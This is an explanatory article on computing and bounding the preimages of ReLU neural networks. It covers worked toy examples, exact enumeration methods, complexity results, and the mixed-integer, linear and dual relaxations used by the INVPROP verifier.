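# Computing preimages of neural networks: proving which inputs can lead to a given output

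## What a preimage is and what it can prove

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and computes another list. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that drives a car. The preimage of the action "drive left" is the set of car positions in which the network chooses that action. For an image classifier, a preimage could be the set of all pictures, sensible or not, that the classifier labels a cat with high confidence.

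Computing preimages is part of neural network verification, the attempt to prove facts about networks mathematically. Testing covers only the inputs tried, even if there are a million of them, while a proof can also cover the rest. Most verification research starts from a set of inputs and bounds the outputs. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that instead starts from a set of outputs and encloses its preimage by passing linear inequalities through the network's layers. The paper applies INVPROP to robot controllers, robustness proofs and classifiers that should recognise unfamiliar inputs.

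The preimage has several names. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses "AllDNN-Verification" interchangeably with bounding the preimage. Where the network controls a machine, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses "backprojection set", and *BernBRS* (2026) uses "backward reachable set".

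### The network, the domain and the output set

In a feed-forward network, values pass through a sequence of layers in one direction. Layer i takes the vector v that the previous layer produced (the first layer takes the input x itself), multiplies it by a matrix of weights W⁽ⁱ⁾ and adds a vector of biases b⁽ⁱ⁾:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾v + b⁽ⁱ⁾

Each entry of z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the pre-activation of one neuron. The neuron then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer skips this step, so its z is the network's output y. Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a fixed function f, and y = f(x).

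A preimage question needs two more things. One is the input domain X, the set of inputs under consideration. It is usually a box, such as all images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The other is the output set, which collects the outputs of interest by means of linear inequalities, Hy + d ≤ 0, where H is a matrix, d is a vector and each row is one inequality. "Class 1 scores at least as high as every other class" fits this form, with one row for each rival class. The preimage is then

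{ x in X : H f(x) + d ≤ 0 }.

Mathematicians write this set as f⁻¹ of the output set, which misleads newcomers because nobody can run a typical network backward. Rober and colleagues explain that a ReLU that outputs 0 could have received any number at or below 0, and that the weight matrices often have no inverse. A single output can therefore come from infinitely many inputs. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) describes the inputs that produce one output level as a set that may fall into disconnected parts. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so it outputs 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1.

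*The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) notes that without a domain, even a single output generally has a preimage that stretches to infinity. Rober and colleagues add a practical reason for fixing the domain in advance. A vehicle at a very high speed could reach an obstacle from far away, so a preimage with no limit on speed would include distant positions. The engineer may know that the vehicle never goes that fast, but the output set does not include that information.

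### An example that can be solved by hand

Kotha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1)

The pre-activations of the two hidden neurons are x and x + 1. The domain is [−2, 2], and the output set is 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02, which in standard form is −y + 1 ≤ 0 and y − 1.02 ≤ 0. The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = −1, so three cases cover the domain.

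| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x + 1) | Output y | Can y lie between 1 and 1.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x < −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| −1 ≤ x < 0 | 0 | x + 1 | x + 1, which is below 1 | No |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x | x + 1 | 2x + 1 | Yes, when 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.01 |

In the last case, 2x + 1 is at least 1 for every x in the range, and it is at most 1.02 exactly when x is at most 0.01. The preimage is therefore the interval [0, 0.01], which is 1/400 of the domain.

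### The forward question and the inverse question

Forward verification fixes a set of inputs and asks what outputs they can give. For the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 in the example, the answer is every output from 1.8 to 2.2. Inverse verification fixes the outputs and asks which inputs can give them, as in the table. Kotha and colleagues put both as minimisation problems, in which the vector c picks a direction to measure along:

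- forward: minimise cᵀf(x) over all x in a given input set;
- inverse: minimise cᵀx over all x in X for which f(x) lies in the output set.

In the inverse problem, we constrain the output and measure the input. Mapping a set of inputs to its outputs and then taking the preimage of those outputs can give a larger set than the original. For example, the inputs from −2 to −1.5 all give the output 0, but the preimage of 0 is the longer interval from −2 to −1.

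The two questions overlap in one case, because "every input in this box gives a safe output" is the same claim as "the unsafe outputs have an empty preimage in this box". A forward verifier proves or disproves that claim. If it is false, the preimage also shows where the unsafe inputs are and how much of the box they fill. Marzari and colleagues list uses for that information: debugging the model, collecting training data where the network goes wrong, and steering a deployed system away from risky regions.

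### What an approximation proves

Computing the exact preimage is impractical for all but small networks, so most methods compute an approximation. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so no input outside it can lead to the given output. An under-approximation contains only inputs that do lead to that output, but it may miss some of them.

An over-approximation is a set that provably contains the whole preimage and may contain other inputs. Suppose someone has proved that [−0.1, 0.05] is an over-approximation in the example. Then no input outside that interval gives an output between 1 and 1.02, so one can rule out x = 1 without running the network. An input inside the interval may still give an output outside that range. For example, the input 0.04 gives 1.08.

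An under-approximation is a set that provably lies inside the preimage but may miss part of it. If [0.002, 0.008] is an under-approximation, then every input in it gives an output in the output set. Inputs outside it may also do so. For example, 0.009 is outside the interval, but its output, 1.018, is in the output set.

Using the wrong kind of approximation can be dangerous. If the outputs are collisions, proving safety requires an over-approximation because, as Rober and colleagues point out, an under-approximation may leave out states that lead to a crash. They recommend under-approximations for checking goals, where every state in the computed set should reach the target. The approximations also bound the proportion of inputs that give the chosen outputs. The over-approximation above fills 3.75% of the domain, so the proportion is at most 3.75%, and the under-approximation proves that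 it is at least 0.15%. (The true figure is 0.25%.) Zhang and colleagues note that an over-approximation therefore cannot prove a guarantee such as "at least 90% of these inputs give the right answer", since some of its volume may lie outside the preimage.

The whole domain is always a valid over-approximation and the empty set is always a valid under-approximation, but neither is useful, so researchers also measure how tight an approximation is. For over-approximations, Kotha and colleagues use the approximation ratio, which is the volume of the over-approximation divided by the volume of the preimage. The best possible ratio is 1. In the example, [−0.1, 0.05] has a ratio of 15, and the whole domain has a ratio of 400. For under-approximations, the measure is coverage, the share of the preimage's volume that the set contains. The best possible coverage is also 1, and [0.002, 0.008] has a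 coverage of 0.6.

Both measures require the volume of the true preimage, which is unknown. Researchers estimate it by drawing random inputs, running the network on each and counting how many outputs land in the output set. Kotha and colleagues drew a million samples in their control experiment. In the toy example, a million samples would give about 2,500 hits, enough to estimate the volume to within a few per cent. The tightness score is therefore a statistical estimate, even where the containment is proved. The score becomes unreliable for very thin preimages and is meaningless for those with no volume. For instance, if the output set were the single value y = 1, the preimage would be the single point x = 0.

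A verifier is sound if it never asserts a false property, and complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no after finitely many steps. Many verifiers are sound but not complete, so they can also return "unknown". For example, suppose no input between 0.02 and 0.04 gives an output in the output set. A sound verifier that has only the over-approximation [−0.1, 0.05] cannot prove this, because that interval overlaps the inputs in question. It has to return "unknown" until it finds a tighter set.

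### Finding one input by gradient descent

Researchers were looking for inputs that give a chosen output long before anyone tried to bound all such inputs at scale. Training computes how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The usual method for finding inputs, network inversion, works the same way but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Williams proposed it in *Inversting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*. Linden and Kindermann arrived at it independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989), according to *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999), and Kindermann and Linden followed with a journal article in 1990.

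On the toy network, the search can target 1.01, the middle of the output set, by reducing the error (y − 1.01)². It starts at x = 1, where the output is 3, and each step subtracts a tenth of the error's slope from x. The input goes from 1 to 0.204, then to 0.045, 0.013 and 0.0066, where the output is about 1.013 and lies in the output set. This input proves that the preimage is not empty, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

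The search does not prove where the preimage ends. A search that starts from x = −0.5 reaches the output set after 18 steps at a different input, x ≈ 0.0008. Linden and Kindermann reported that the result depends on the starting point, and Lu and colleagues call such results "random inversions" for that reason. A search from x = −1.5 fails because both neurons are off there, so the slope is zero and the input never moves. Someone who tried only that starting point might wrongly conclude that no input gives the target. More starting points would yield more members of the preimage, but no number of them can rule out others.

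Lu and colleagues came closer to a bound by searching for the smallest and largest values of a given coordinate among all inputs that give the chosen output. These two values mark the range of the preimage along that coordinate. However, this optimisation problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum. If it stops at x = 0.003 in the example, which is above the true minimum, the reported range leaves out real members of the preimage. A verifier's range can be too wide but must not leave out any members, so the verifier has to prove a value that the true minimum cannot go below, such as the valid but loose bound of −0.1.

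### Why forward verifiers struggle with the inverse question

Forward verifiers already prove such limits for outputs, so it is natural to try them on preimages. They work from the input towards the output, computing proven lower and upper limits, called intermediate bounds, on the pre-activation of every hidden neuron. If a neuron's bounds are both positive or both negative, its ReLU acts as a linear function and the verifier can treat it exactly. If the bounds allow both signs, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to replace the ReLU with linear inequalities that contain its graph. Wider bounds make these inequalities looser, which makes the verifier's later results less precise.

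In a typical forward problem, the input set is small, such as slightly altered versions of one photograph, and many neurons' pre-activations keep the same sign across it. In the toy network with x between 0.4 and 0.6, the two pre-activations lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [1.4, 1.6], so neither neuron is unstable and the verifier's answer is exact.

The inverse problem has no small input set to start from, only the domain, which is the whole valid range of x. Kotha and colleagues warn that the intermediate bounds may then be very loose or vacuous, and that in some control problems the domain may be unbounded. In the toy network, x between −2 and 2 gives pre-activation bounds of [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], so both neurons are unstable, and the output bounds are [0, 5]. These output bounds are exact, since the network produces every output from 0 to 5, but they don't show which inputs produce an output between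 1 and 1.02. The output constraint would narrow the search, but standard forward bound propagation can't carry it back to earlier neurons.

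## Exact preimages and why they are expensive

In the toy network, the forward verifier had to allow for each neuron being either on or off. If we know which neurons are on, we don't need to approximate. An activation pattern records whether each hidden neuron's ReLU is on or off. Once the pattern is fixed, the network only multiplies, adds, copies and zeroes values, so it computes a linear function plus a constant.

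For a network with one hidden layer, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. For all inputs with that pattern,

f(x) = W⁽²⁾D(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾.

The inputs that share a pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron: the pre-activation is at least 0 if the neuron is on and at most 0 if it is off. Together with the bounds of the domain, these inequalities define a polytope, called a linear region. The same holds in deeper networks, because fixing the first layer's neurons makes the second layer's pre-activations linear in x, and so on through the layers. Inside a linear region, the output condition Hf(x) + d ≤ 0 is also linear in x, so it only adds a few more inequalities. Each region therefore contributes one polytope, often empty, and the exact preimage is their union. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational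 Certificates* (2025) states this structure as a theorem and remarks that the whole field relies on it implicitly.

An exact preimage can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to test. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to approximate the parabola x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, where the outputs go up to 20. They then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, and found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The real parabola takes those values from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. The network therefore still has two branches outside its training range, but they are in the wrong places and are not symmetric.

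### Pulling an output set back through a layer

One can compute the preimage by starting from the output set and undoing the layers one at a time. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) gives a formula for each kind of step.

The linear step is a substitution. Suppose the acceptable values of z are those with Az ≤ c, and the layer computes z = Wv + b. Then the acceptable values of v are those with

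AWv ≤ c − Ab.

Each half-space turns into one half-space, and W does not need an inverse.

The ReLU step makes exact preimages hard to compute. Suppose v = ReLU(z) and the acceptable values of v are those with Av ≤ c. For each on/off pattern, with its matrix D, the acceptable values of z are those with ADz ≤ c whose signs match the pattern. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, so the preimage of one polytope can consist of as many as 2ⁿ polytopes.

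In the toy network, the two hidden neurons' outputs must sum to between 1 and 1.02. The ReLU step gives four cases, and substituting z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 1 turns each case into a condition on the input x.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Acceptable pre-activations | Inputs that produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0, 1 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.02 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.01 |
| off | on | z₁ ≤ 0, 1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1.02 | x = 0 |
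| on | off | 1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1.02, z₂ ≤ 0 | none: x would have to be at least 1 and at most −1 |
| off | off | none: the sum is 0 | none |

The union is [0, 0.01], as before. The case with only neuron 1 on is wasted work, because it gives a nonempty set of pre-activations, and only the next step back shows that no input produces them. In a deep network, such a set may split many more times before the procedure finds that no input leads to it. With k layers of n neurons, the number of polytopes can reach 2ᵏⁿ, and Forets and Schilling found in experiments with wide layers that most of the sets were empty. They trace the backward procedure to an algorithm by Maire that predates the popularity of ReLUs, and point out that researchers who later worked on neural controllers seem unaware of it.

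### How many patterns occur

The toy network has four conceivable patterns, but only three can occur, because x cannot be positive while x + 1 is negative. The gap widens quickly with more neurons. In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 pieces, whereas 20 neurons have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a trained network of this size with 91 linear regions in its bounded input space.

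Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, suggest that for N hidden neurons, N raised to the number of inputs is a better practical estimate than 2ᴺ. This is encouraging for a controller that reads two or three sensors, but not for an image classifier with 784 pixels and 100 neurons, since 100⁷⁸⁴ is far larger than 2¹⁰⁰.

### Algorithms that work backward, sideways or by simplifying

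Matoba and Fleuret repeat the linear step and the ReLU step until they reach the input. They developed the method for networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, choosing among five advisories such as "weak left" and "strong right". An earlier safety analysis had divided the possible positions into cells and verified each cell separately. A cell that straddles the border between two advisories has to count as giving both, which makes the analysis too pessimistic. The share of the volume in such cells falls slowly as the grid gets finer. It is at least 5.1% with 40 cells along each of three dimensions, and still 1% with 200 (8 million cells in all). Exact preimages avoid this problem because they give the network's actual border. However, Matoba and Fleuret plotted preimages for a network with only 16 hidden neurons, and they fixed the angle of approach, which left two inputs.

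Vincent and Schwager avoid the impossible patterns by exploring the input space directly. Their algorithm, RPM, runs the network on one starting input, reads off the activation pattern and writes down the inequalities that define that pattern's linear region. Many of these inequalities are redundant, so RPM solves linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) to find the ones that form the region's walls. To get the activation pattern of the neighbouring region behind each wall, RPM flips the neuron that defines the wall, then rechecks any neurons whose inequalities placed no constraint on the input in the old region. It intersects each region with the output condition and continues until there are no unvisited neighbours.

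On the toy network, RPM could start at x = 1.5, where both neurons are on. This region's only wall inside the domain is at x = 0. RPM crosses it into the region from −1 to 0, then crosses the wall at −1 into the region where both neurons are off. It stops after these three regions without ever checking the impossible pattern.

RPM can also stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region. On ACAS Xu, a standard set of aircraft-avoidance networks, it found unsafe inputs many times faster than the fastest existing exact method. When there were none, it had to visit every region and took about twice as long as that method. For a learned model of a pendulum, RPM computed forward and backward sets over 50 time steps in 87 seconds on a laptop.

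Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, also work backward, but they simplify the set at every layer, so they get an over-approximation or an under-approximation of the preimage. They use Craig's interpolation theorem from logic. If formulas A and B contradict each other, there is a third formula, called an interpolant, that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables they share. At each layer, A describes all the values that lead into the set already computed for the next layer. B describes the values produced at that layer by a sample of inputs whose outputs miss the output set. The interpolant contains everything in A, so it is a sound over-approximation, and it excludes every sampled miss, which keeps it reasonably tight.

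Dathathri and colleagues tried this on a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons that predicts which quadrant a point lies in. The over-approximation of the preimage of "third quadrant" was a union of five polytopes, and the under-approximation was a union of two. The slow step is checking that the interpolant contains A, which still requires reasoning about the on/off choices within a layer. They found that the run time grew exponentially with layer width but almost linearly with the number of layers. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, each over-approximation took under five minutes.

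### What exactness cost in practice

Zhang and colleagues timed Matoba and Fleuret's method on two small tasks. The first was a parking network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, which assigns each position in a square to one of four parking lots. Each of the four exact preimages consisted of 7 to 20 polytopes and took a little under an hour (3,111 to 3,207 seconds) to compute. The second task used nine aircraft-avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons, for which the method took 6,363 seconds on average and returned 131 polytopes.

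These times hardly depend on how many polytopes the preimage contains. The parking preimage with 7 polytopes took 3,184 seconds and the one with 20 took 3,197. The times do grow with the number of patterns. One extra neuron doubled the average time, and dividing the averages by 2²⁰ and 2²¹ gives about 3.03 milliseconds per pattern in both cases. So the implementation probably worked through every pattern, including the vast majority that no input can produce. At that rate, 40 neurons would take more than a century. Zhang and colleagues report that the method could not handle their controllers, the smallest of which have two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

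Some of this computation is avoidable. The parking network has at most 211 linear regions, and the aircraft networks, which had three varying inputs, have at most 1,562. An algorithm that visits only those regions would need far less computation. The timings are good evidence that trying every pattern is impractical, but they don't show that computing exact preimages of such small networks has to take an hour.

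### Two hardness results

Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any algorithm can find exact preimages quickly for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a preimage contains any input is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if there is a quick way to check a proposed solution, which here means running the network on the proposed input. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it. A fast algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially) for this problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

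The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, set out the pieces of the translation. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

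1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last layer adds up the clauses. If there are m of them, the output is m exactly when all the clauses are true, so the preimage of m is non-empty exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This version works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, setting every variable to ½ makes every clause output 1, even in a puzzle with no solution. A few more neurons can fix this. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. We can define the output set so that this distance is at most 0.1 for each variable and each clause outputs at least 0.9. A false clause can then output at most 0.3, so the preimage consists of small cubes with sides of 0.1, one for each solution of the puzzle.

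Measuring or listing the preimage is at least as hard as deciding whether it is empty, and probably much harder. #P is the class of counting problems whose answer is the number of solutions to an NP problem. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the inputs in a preimage is #P-complete when the inputs lie on a finite grid. They use the same translation, in which each solution of the puzzle matches exactly one input, so the two counts are equal. The cubes extend the argument to volume. With k variables, each cube has volume 0.1ᵏ, so dividing the total volume by 0.1ᵏ gives the number of solutions. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that returning the whole set, which they call AllDNN-Verification, is #P-hard too, because a complete list also gives the count.

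Both results concern the worst case over all networks. The translation needs one input for every logical variable, so its hard examples have many inputs. With only two inputs and one hidden layer, the number of linear regions grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, so exact computation can be feasible for well over 20 neurons. Real networks with many inputs may also be easier than the worst case. Mixed-integer solvers, which treat each neuron's on/off choice as a 0/1 variable, take advantage of this by ruling out many on/off patterns at once.

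Approximating the volume can also be hard. Marzari and colleagues note that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the true count unless P = NP. Such an answer would be zero for an empty preimage and positive for any other, so it would settle the NP-complete question of whether the preimage is empty. Random sampling avoids this limit because it limits the absolute error rather than the relative error. With 10,000 random samples, it can usually estimate the preimage's share of the domain to within about one percentage point, regardless of the number of input dimensions. But it cannot reliably distinguish a very small preimage from an empty one.

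Neither result rules out a fast algorithm that returns a sound over-approximation with no guarantee of tightness. The practical challenge is to find an over-approximation much smaller than the whole domain without enumerating the patterns.

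## Enclosing a preimage with half-spaces

One way to enclose a preimage without listing activation patterns is to intersect half-spaces that contain it. For a chosen direction c, proving that cᵀx ≥ b for some number b and every input x in the preimage rules out all inputs with cᵀx < b. The remaining inputs form a half-space, and several such half-spaces can together bound a polytope that contains the preimage.

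In the toy network, the directions c = 1 and c = −1 correspond to x and −x, whose smallest values over the preimage are 0 and −0.01. The two half-spaces are therefore x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ −0.01, which is the same as x ≤ 0.01. Their intersection is exactly the preimage, [0, 0.01].

### Why any proven bound is enough

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a preimage P is the smallest convex set that contains P. Let m(c) be the minimum of cᵀx' over all x' in P. Kotha and colleagues start from a standard fact of convex geometry:

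convex hull of P = the intersection, over all directions c, of { x : cᵀx ≥ m(c) }.

Each half-space on the right contains P, by the definition of m(c), and is convex, so it also contains the hull. For any point q outside the hull, some flat boundary separates q from the hull. If c is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the hull, then cᵀq < m(c), so the half-space for that c excludes q. The intersection therefore contains no points outside the hull.

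We can compute only finitely many of these half-spaces, but their intersection still contains P, because leaving out the others can only enlarge it. Any proven lower bound b on m(c) can also replace the exact minimum. Every x in P satisfies cᵀx ≥ m(c) ≥ b, so using b only moves the boundary outward.

A linear inequality such as "the robot is at least two metres from the wall" holds throughout the preimage exactly when it holds throughout the hull, so checking the hull is enough. But the hull's volume can be a poor estimate of the preimage's. For example, the absolute-value network outputs 1 only at x = −1 and x = 1, but the hull of those two points is the whole interval between them. Adding half-spaces in more directions cannot shrink the enclosure below the hull, so a tighter enclosure requires splitting the domain and enclosing the part of the preimage in each piece separately.

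### Choosing the directions

With two inputs, Kotha and colleagues use 40 lines, each rotated 9° from the last, which makes a full turn. That is plenty for most shapes. If the preimage were a disc, the 40 lines would enclose it with 0.2% excess area, compared with 27% for a square.

With d inputs, bounding each coordinate separately takes at least 2d half-spaces, a lower and an upper limit for each, which together form a box. An image with 784 pixels needs 1,568. Sometimes only a few coordinates matter. For a drone model with six state variables, Kotha and colleagues bounded only the three that describe position, which took six half-spaces.

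Boxes fit poorly around preimages that lie at an angle to the axes. Suppose the preimage is a thin diagonal strip, where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.01. The tightest box is the whole unit square, which has about 50 times the strip's area. Adding the half-spaces x₁ − x₂ ≥ −0.01 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ −0.01 to the box gives the strip exactly. In two dimensions, a set of evenly spaced directions will include one close to the direction needed, but the number of directions required for the same spacing grows exponentially with dimension. Kotha and colleagues accept this limit and leave the choice of better directions to whoever knows the application. They expect their method to work best with boxes in high dimensions and to struggle with shapes such as spheres. In ten dimensions, the tightest box around a ball has about 400 times the ball's volume.

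Adding a direction c takes little extra computation, because the bounds on the hidden neurons depend on the domain and the output set but not on c. A verifier can compute them once and reuse them for every half-space.

### The exact program

The remaining step is to find m(c) or a provable lower bound on it. This is the inverse minimisation problem from the first section, in which everything is linear except the ReLUs.

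Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how to write a ReLU with linear inequalities and one on/off variable. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation, with proven bounds l ≤ z ≤ u where l < 0 < u. Let a be the neuron's output, and let s be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints are

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ us
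- a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 0, the third line forces a to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If s = 1, the fourth line becomes a ≤ z. Together with the second line, this gives a = z, and the first line then requires z ≥ 0. In both cases, a = max(0, z). Only unstable neurons need the variable s.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its minimum is exactly m(c), so on the toy network it returns 0 and 0.01. The enclosure is now larger than the preimage only because it uses finitely many directions and fills in the convex hull. But solving the program is NP-hard, for the reason given in the previous section, and run times can be long even on small networks. Kotha and colleagues ran it on a classifier with two inputs and layers of 200, 200, 3 and 2 neurons. Computing the 40 half-spaces took 1,562 seconds, and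 the resulting enclosure had an approximation ratio of 1.47. Most of the excess probably comes from the hull, because the preimage is not convex and 40 directions are many for a plane.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

The on/off variables are what make the program hard, so the next step is to let each s take any value between 0 and 1. The program becomes an ordinary linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. The variable s then drops out. The third constraint requires s ≥ a/u and the fourth requires s ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l), and a suitable s exists exactly when the first of these limits is no greater than the second. Rearranging leaves three inequalities for each unstable neuron:

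- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of a against z, they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower edges are the ReLU itself, and the upper edge joins its endpoints. Ehlers (2017) introduced this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The triangle's area is u × (−l)/2, so it shrinks as either bound approaches zero.

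In the toy network, the pre-activation bounds over the whole domain are [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], so the upper edges of the two triangles are

a₁ ≤ 2(x + 2)/4 = 0.5x + 1

a₂ ≤ 3(x + 2)/4 = 0.75x + 1.5

Since y = a₁ + a₂, adding the upper bounds on a₁ and a₂ gives y ≤ 1.25x + 2.5. The output set requires y ≥ 1, so 1.25x + 2.5 ≥ 1, and hence x ≥ −1.2. The lower edges give a₁ ≥ x and a₂ ≥ x + 1, so y ≥ 2x + 1. The output set also requires y ≤ 1.02, so 2x + 1 ≤ 1.02, and hence x ≤ 0.01.

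The linear program therefore proves that the preimage lies in [−1.2, 0.01]. This rules out about 70% of the domain, which forward bound propagation could not do, but the interval is still 121 times as long as the true preimage. It is loose only at its lower end. Near x = 0.01 both neurons are on, so the edge a ≥ z agrees with the ReLU. At x = −1.2 both neurons are off and the output is 0, but the triangles allow a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.6, which add up to 1.

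*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU when only l and u are known. It can lose precision when z depends on several earlier values. Suppose v₁ and v₂ lie between 0 and 1, and z = v₁ + v₂ − 1. The triangle gives a ≤ (v₁ + v₂)/2, so it permits a = 0.5 at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, where the neuron's true output is 0. Adding the valid inequalities a ≤ v₁ and a ≤ v₂ removes that error. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives all the inequalities of this kind, which give the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron together with its weighted sum.

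Even that would not help on the toy network. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 5) both lie on the network's graph, and the segment between them passes through (−1.2, 1). Any convex set that contains the graph over the whole domain must also contain this point, whose output is in the output set. So a method that first encloses the graph in a convex set and then imposes the output condition cannot prove a tighter bound than x ≥ −1.2 unless it starts from a narrower input range.

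### From the linear program to a dual bound

General-purpose solvers are often slow on the large linear programs that neural networks produce. The last step in the chain avoids these solvers by using the dual problem. In effect, it multiplies the program's inequalities by non-negative weights and adds them to get a single inequality of the form cᵀx ≥ b. The derivation of x ≥ −1.2 above is a sum of this sort. Every choice of weights gives a valid b, and the best choice gives exactly the minimum of the linear program, so the dual step loosens the bound only when the search for weights misses the best choice. INVPROP searches for the weights by bound propagation.

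Each problem in the chain gives a number no higher than the one before it. The mixed-integer program minimises over the preimage itself. The linear program minimises the same quantity over a larger set, because every real input still satisfies the triangle inequalities, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. A dual bound is at most the minimum of the linear program. A lower number puts the boundary further out, so for the same directions and intermediate bounds the sets are nested:

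preimage ⊆ mixed-integer set ⊆ linear-program set ⊆ dual set.

The loss of tightness can be substantial. On the two-input classifier that took 1,562 seconds with the mixed-integer program, INVPROP took 3.8 seconds, but its approximation ratio was 4.39 rather than 1.47. Salman and colleagues measured the effect of each step separately on forward problems. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, they computed proven upper limits on the share of test images that it misclassifies, or could misclassify after tiny changes to the pixels. The mixed-integer program gave a limit of 5.78%, even though the solver sometimes ran out of time. The linear program gave 10.04%. A fast dual method that sets its weights by a fixed rule, and also uses looser intermediate bounds, gave 13.40%. The triangles raised the limit more than the dual step did here, and Salman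 and colleagues conclude that better solvers alone will not close the gap.

### Why the intermediate bounds matter so much

All of these problems use the bounds l and u of each neuron. Any valid bounds give the same answer in the mixed-integer program, but the linear program's answer depends on them because they fix the upper edge of each triangle. The table shows what the toy linear program proves about the same preimage from four sets of valid bounds.

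| Bounds on x (neuron 1) | Bounds on x + 1 (neuron 2) | Upper limit on y | Proven interval | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−100, 100] | [−100, 100] | x + 100.5 | [−2, 0.01] | 201 |
| [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] | 1.25x + 2.5 | [−1.2, 0.01] | 121 |
| [−0.5, 2] | [0.5, 3] | 1.8x + 1.4 | [−0.22, 0.01] | 23 |
| [0, 0.01] | [1, 1.01] | 2x + 1 | [0, 0.01] | 1 |

With the crude bounds in the top row, y ≥ 1 only gives x ≥ −99.5, so the lower end is just the edge of the domain. In the third row the second neuron has become stable and the first triangle is smaller. Someone who had managed to prove x ≥ −0.5 could feed that in and get x ≥ −0.22 back, more than they put in. (The bottom row is only there for comparison, since the first neuron's pre-activation is x itself and its true bounds are already the answer.)

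Good bounds also speed up the exact program. Tjeng and colleagues tested this by verifying the robustness of a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs to pixel changes of up to 0.1. When they computed the bounds over that small region, only about 121 neurons per image were possibly unstable, and the solver took 0.08 seconds on average. It took 56 seconds when they computed the bounds over all valid images and imposed the small region afterwards. An inverse problem also starts with bounds over all valid inputs, because no small region is given.

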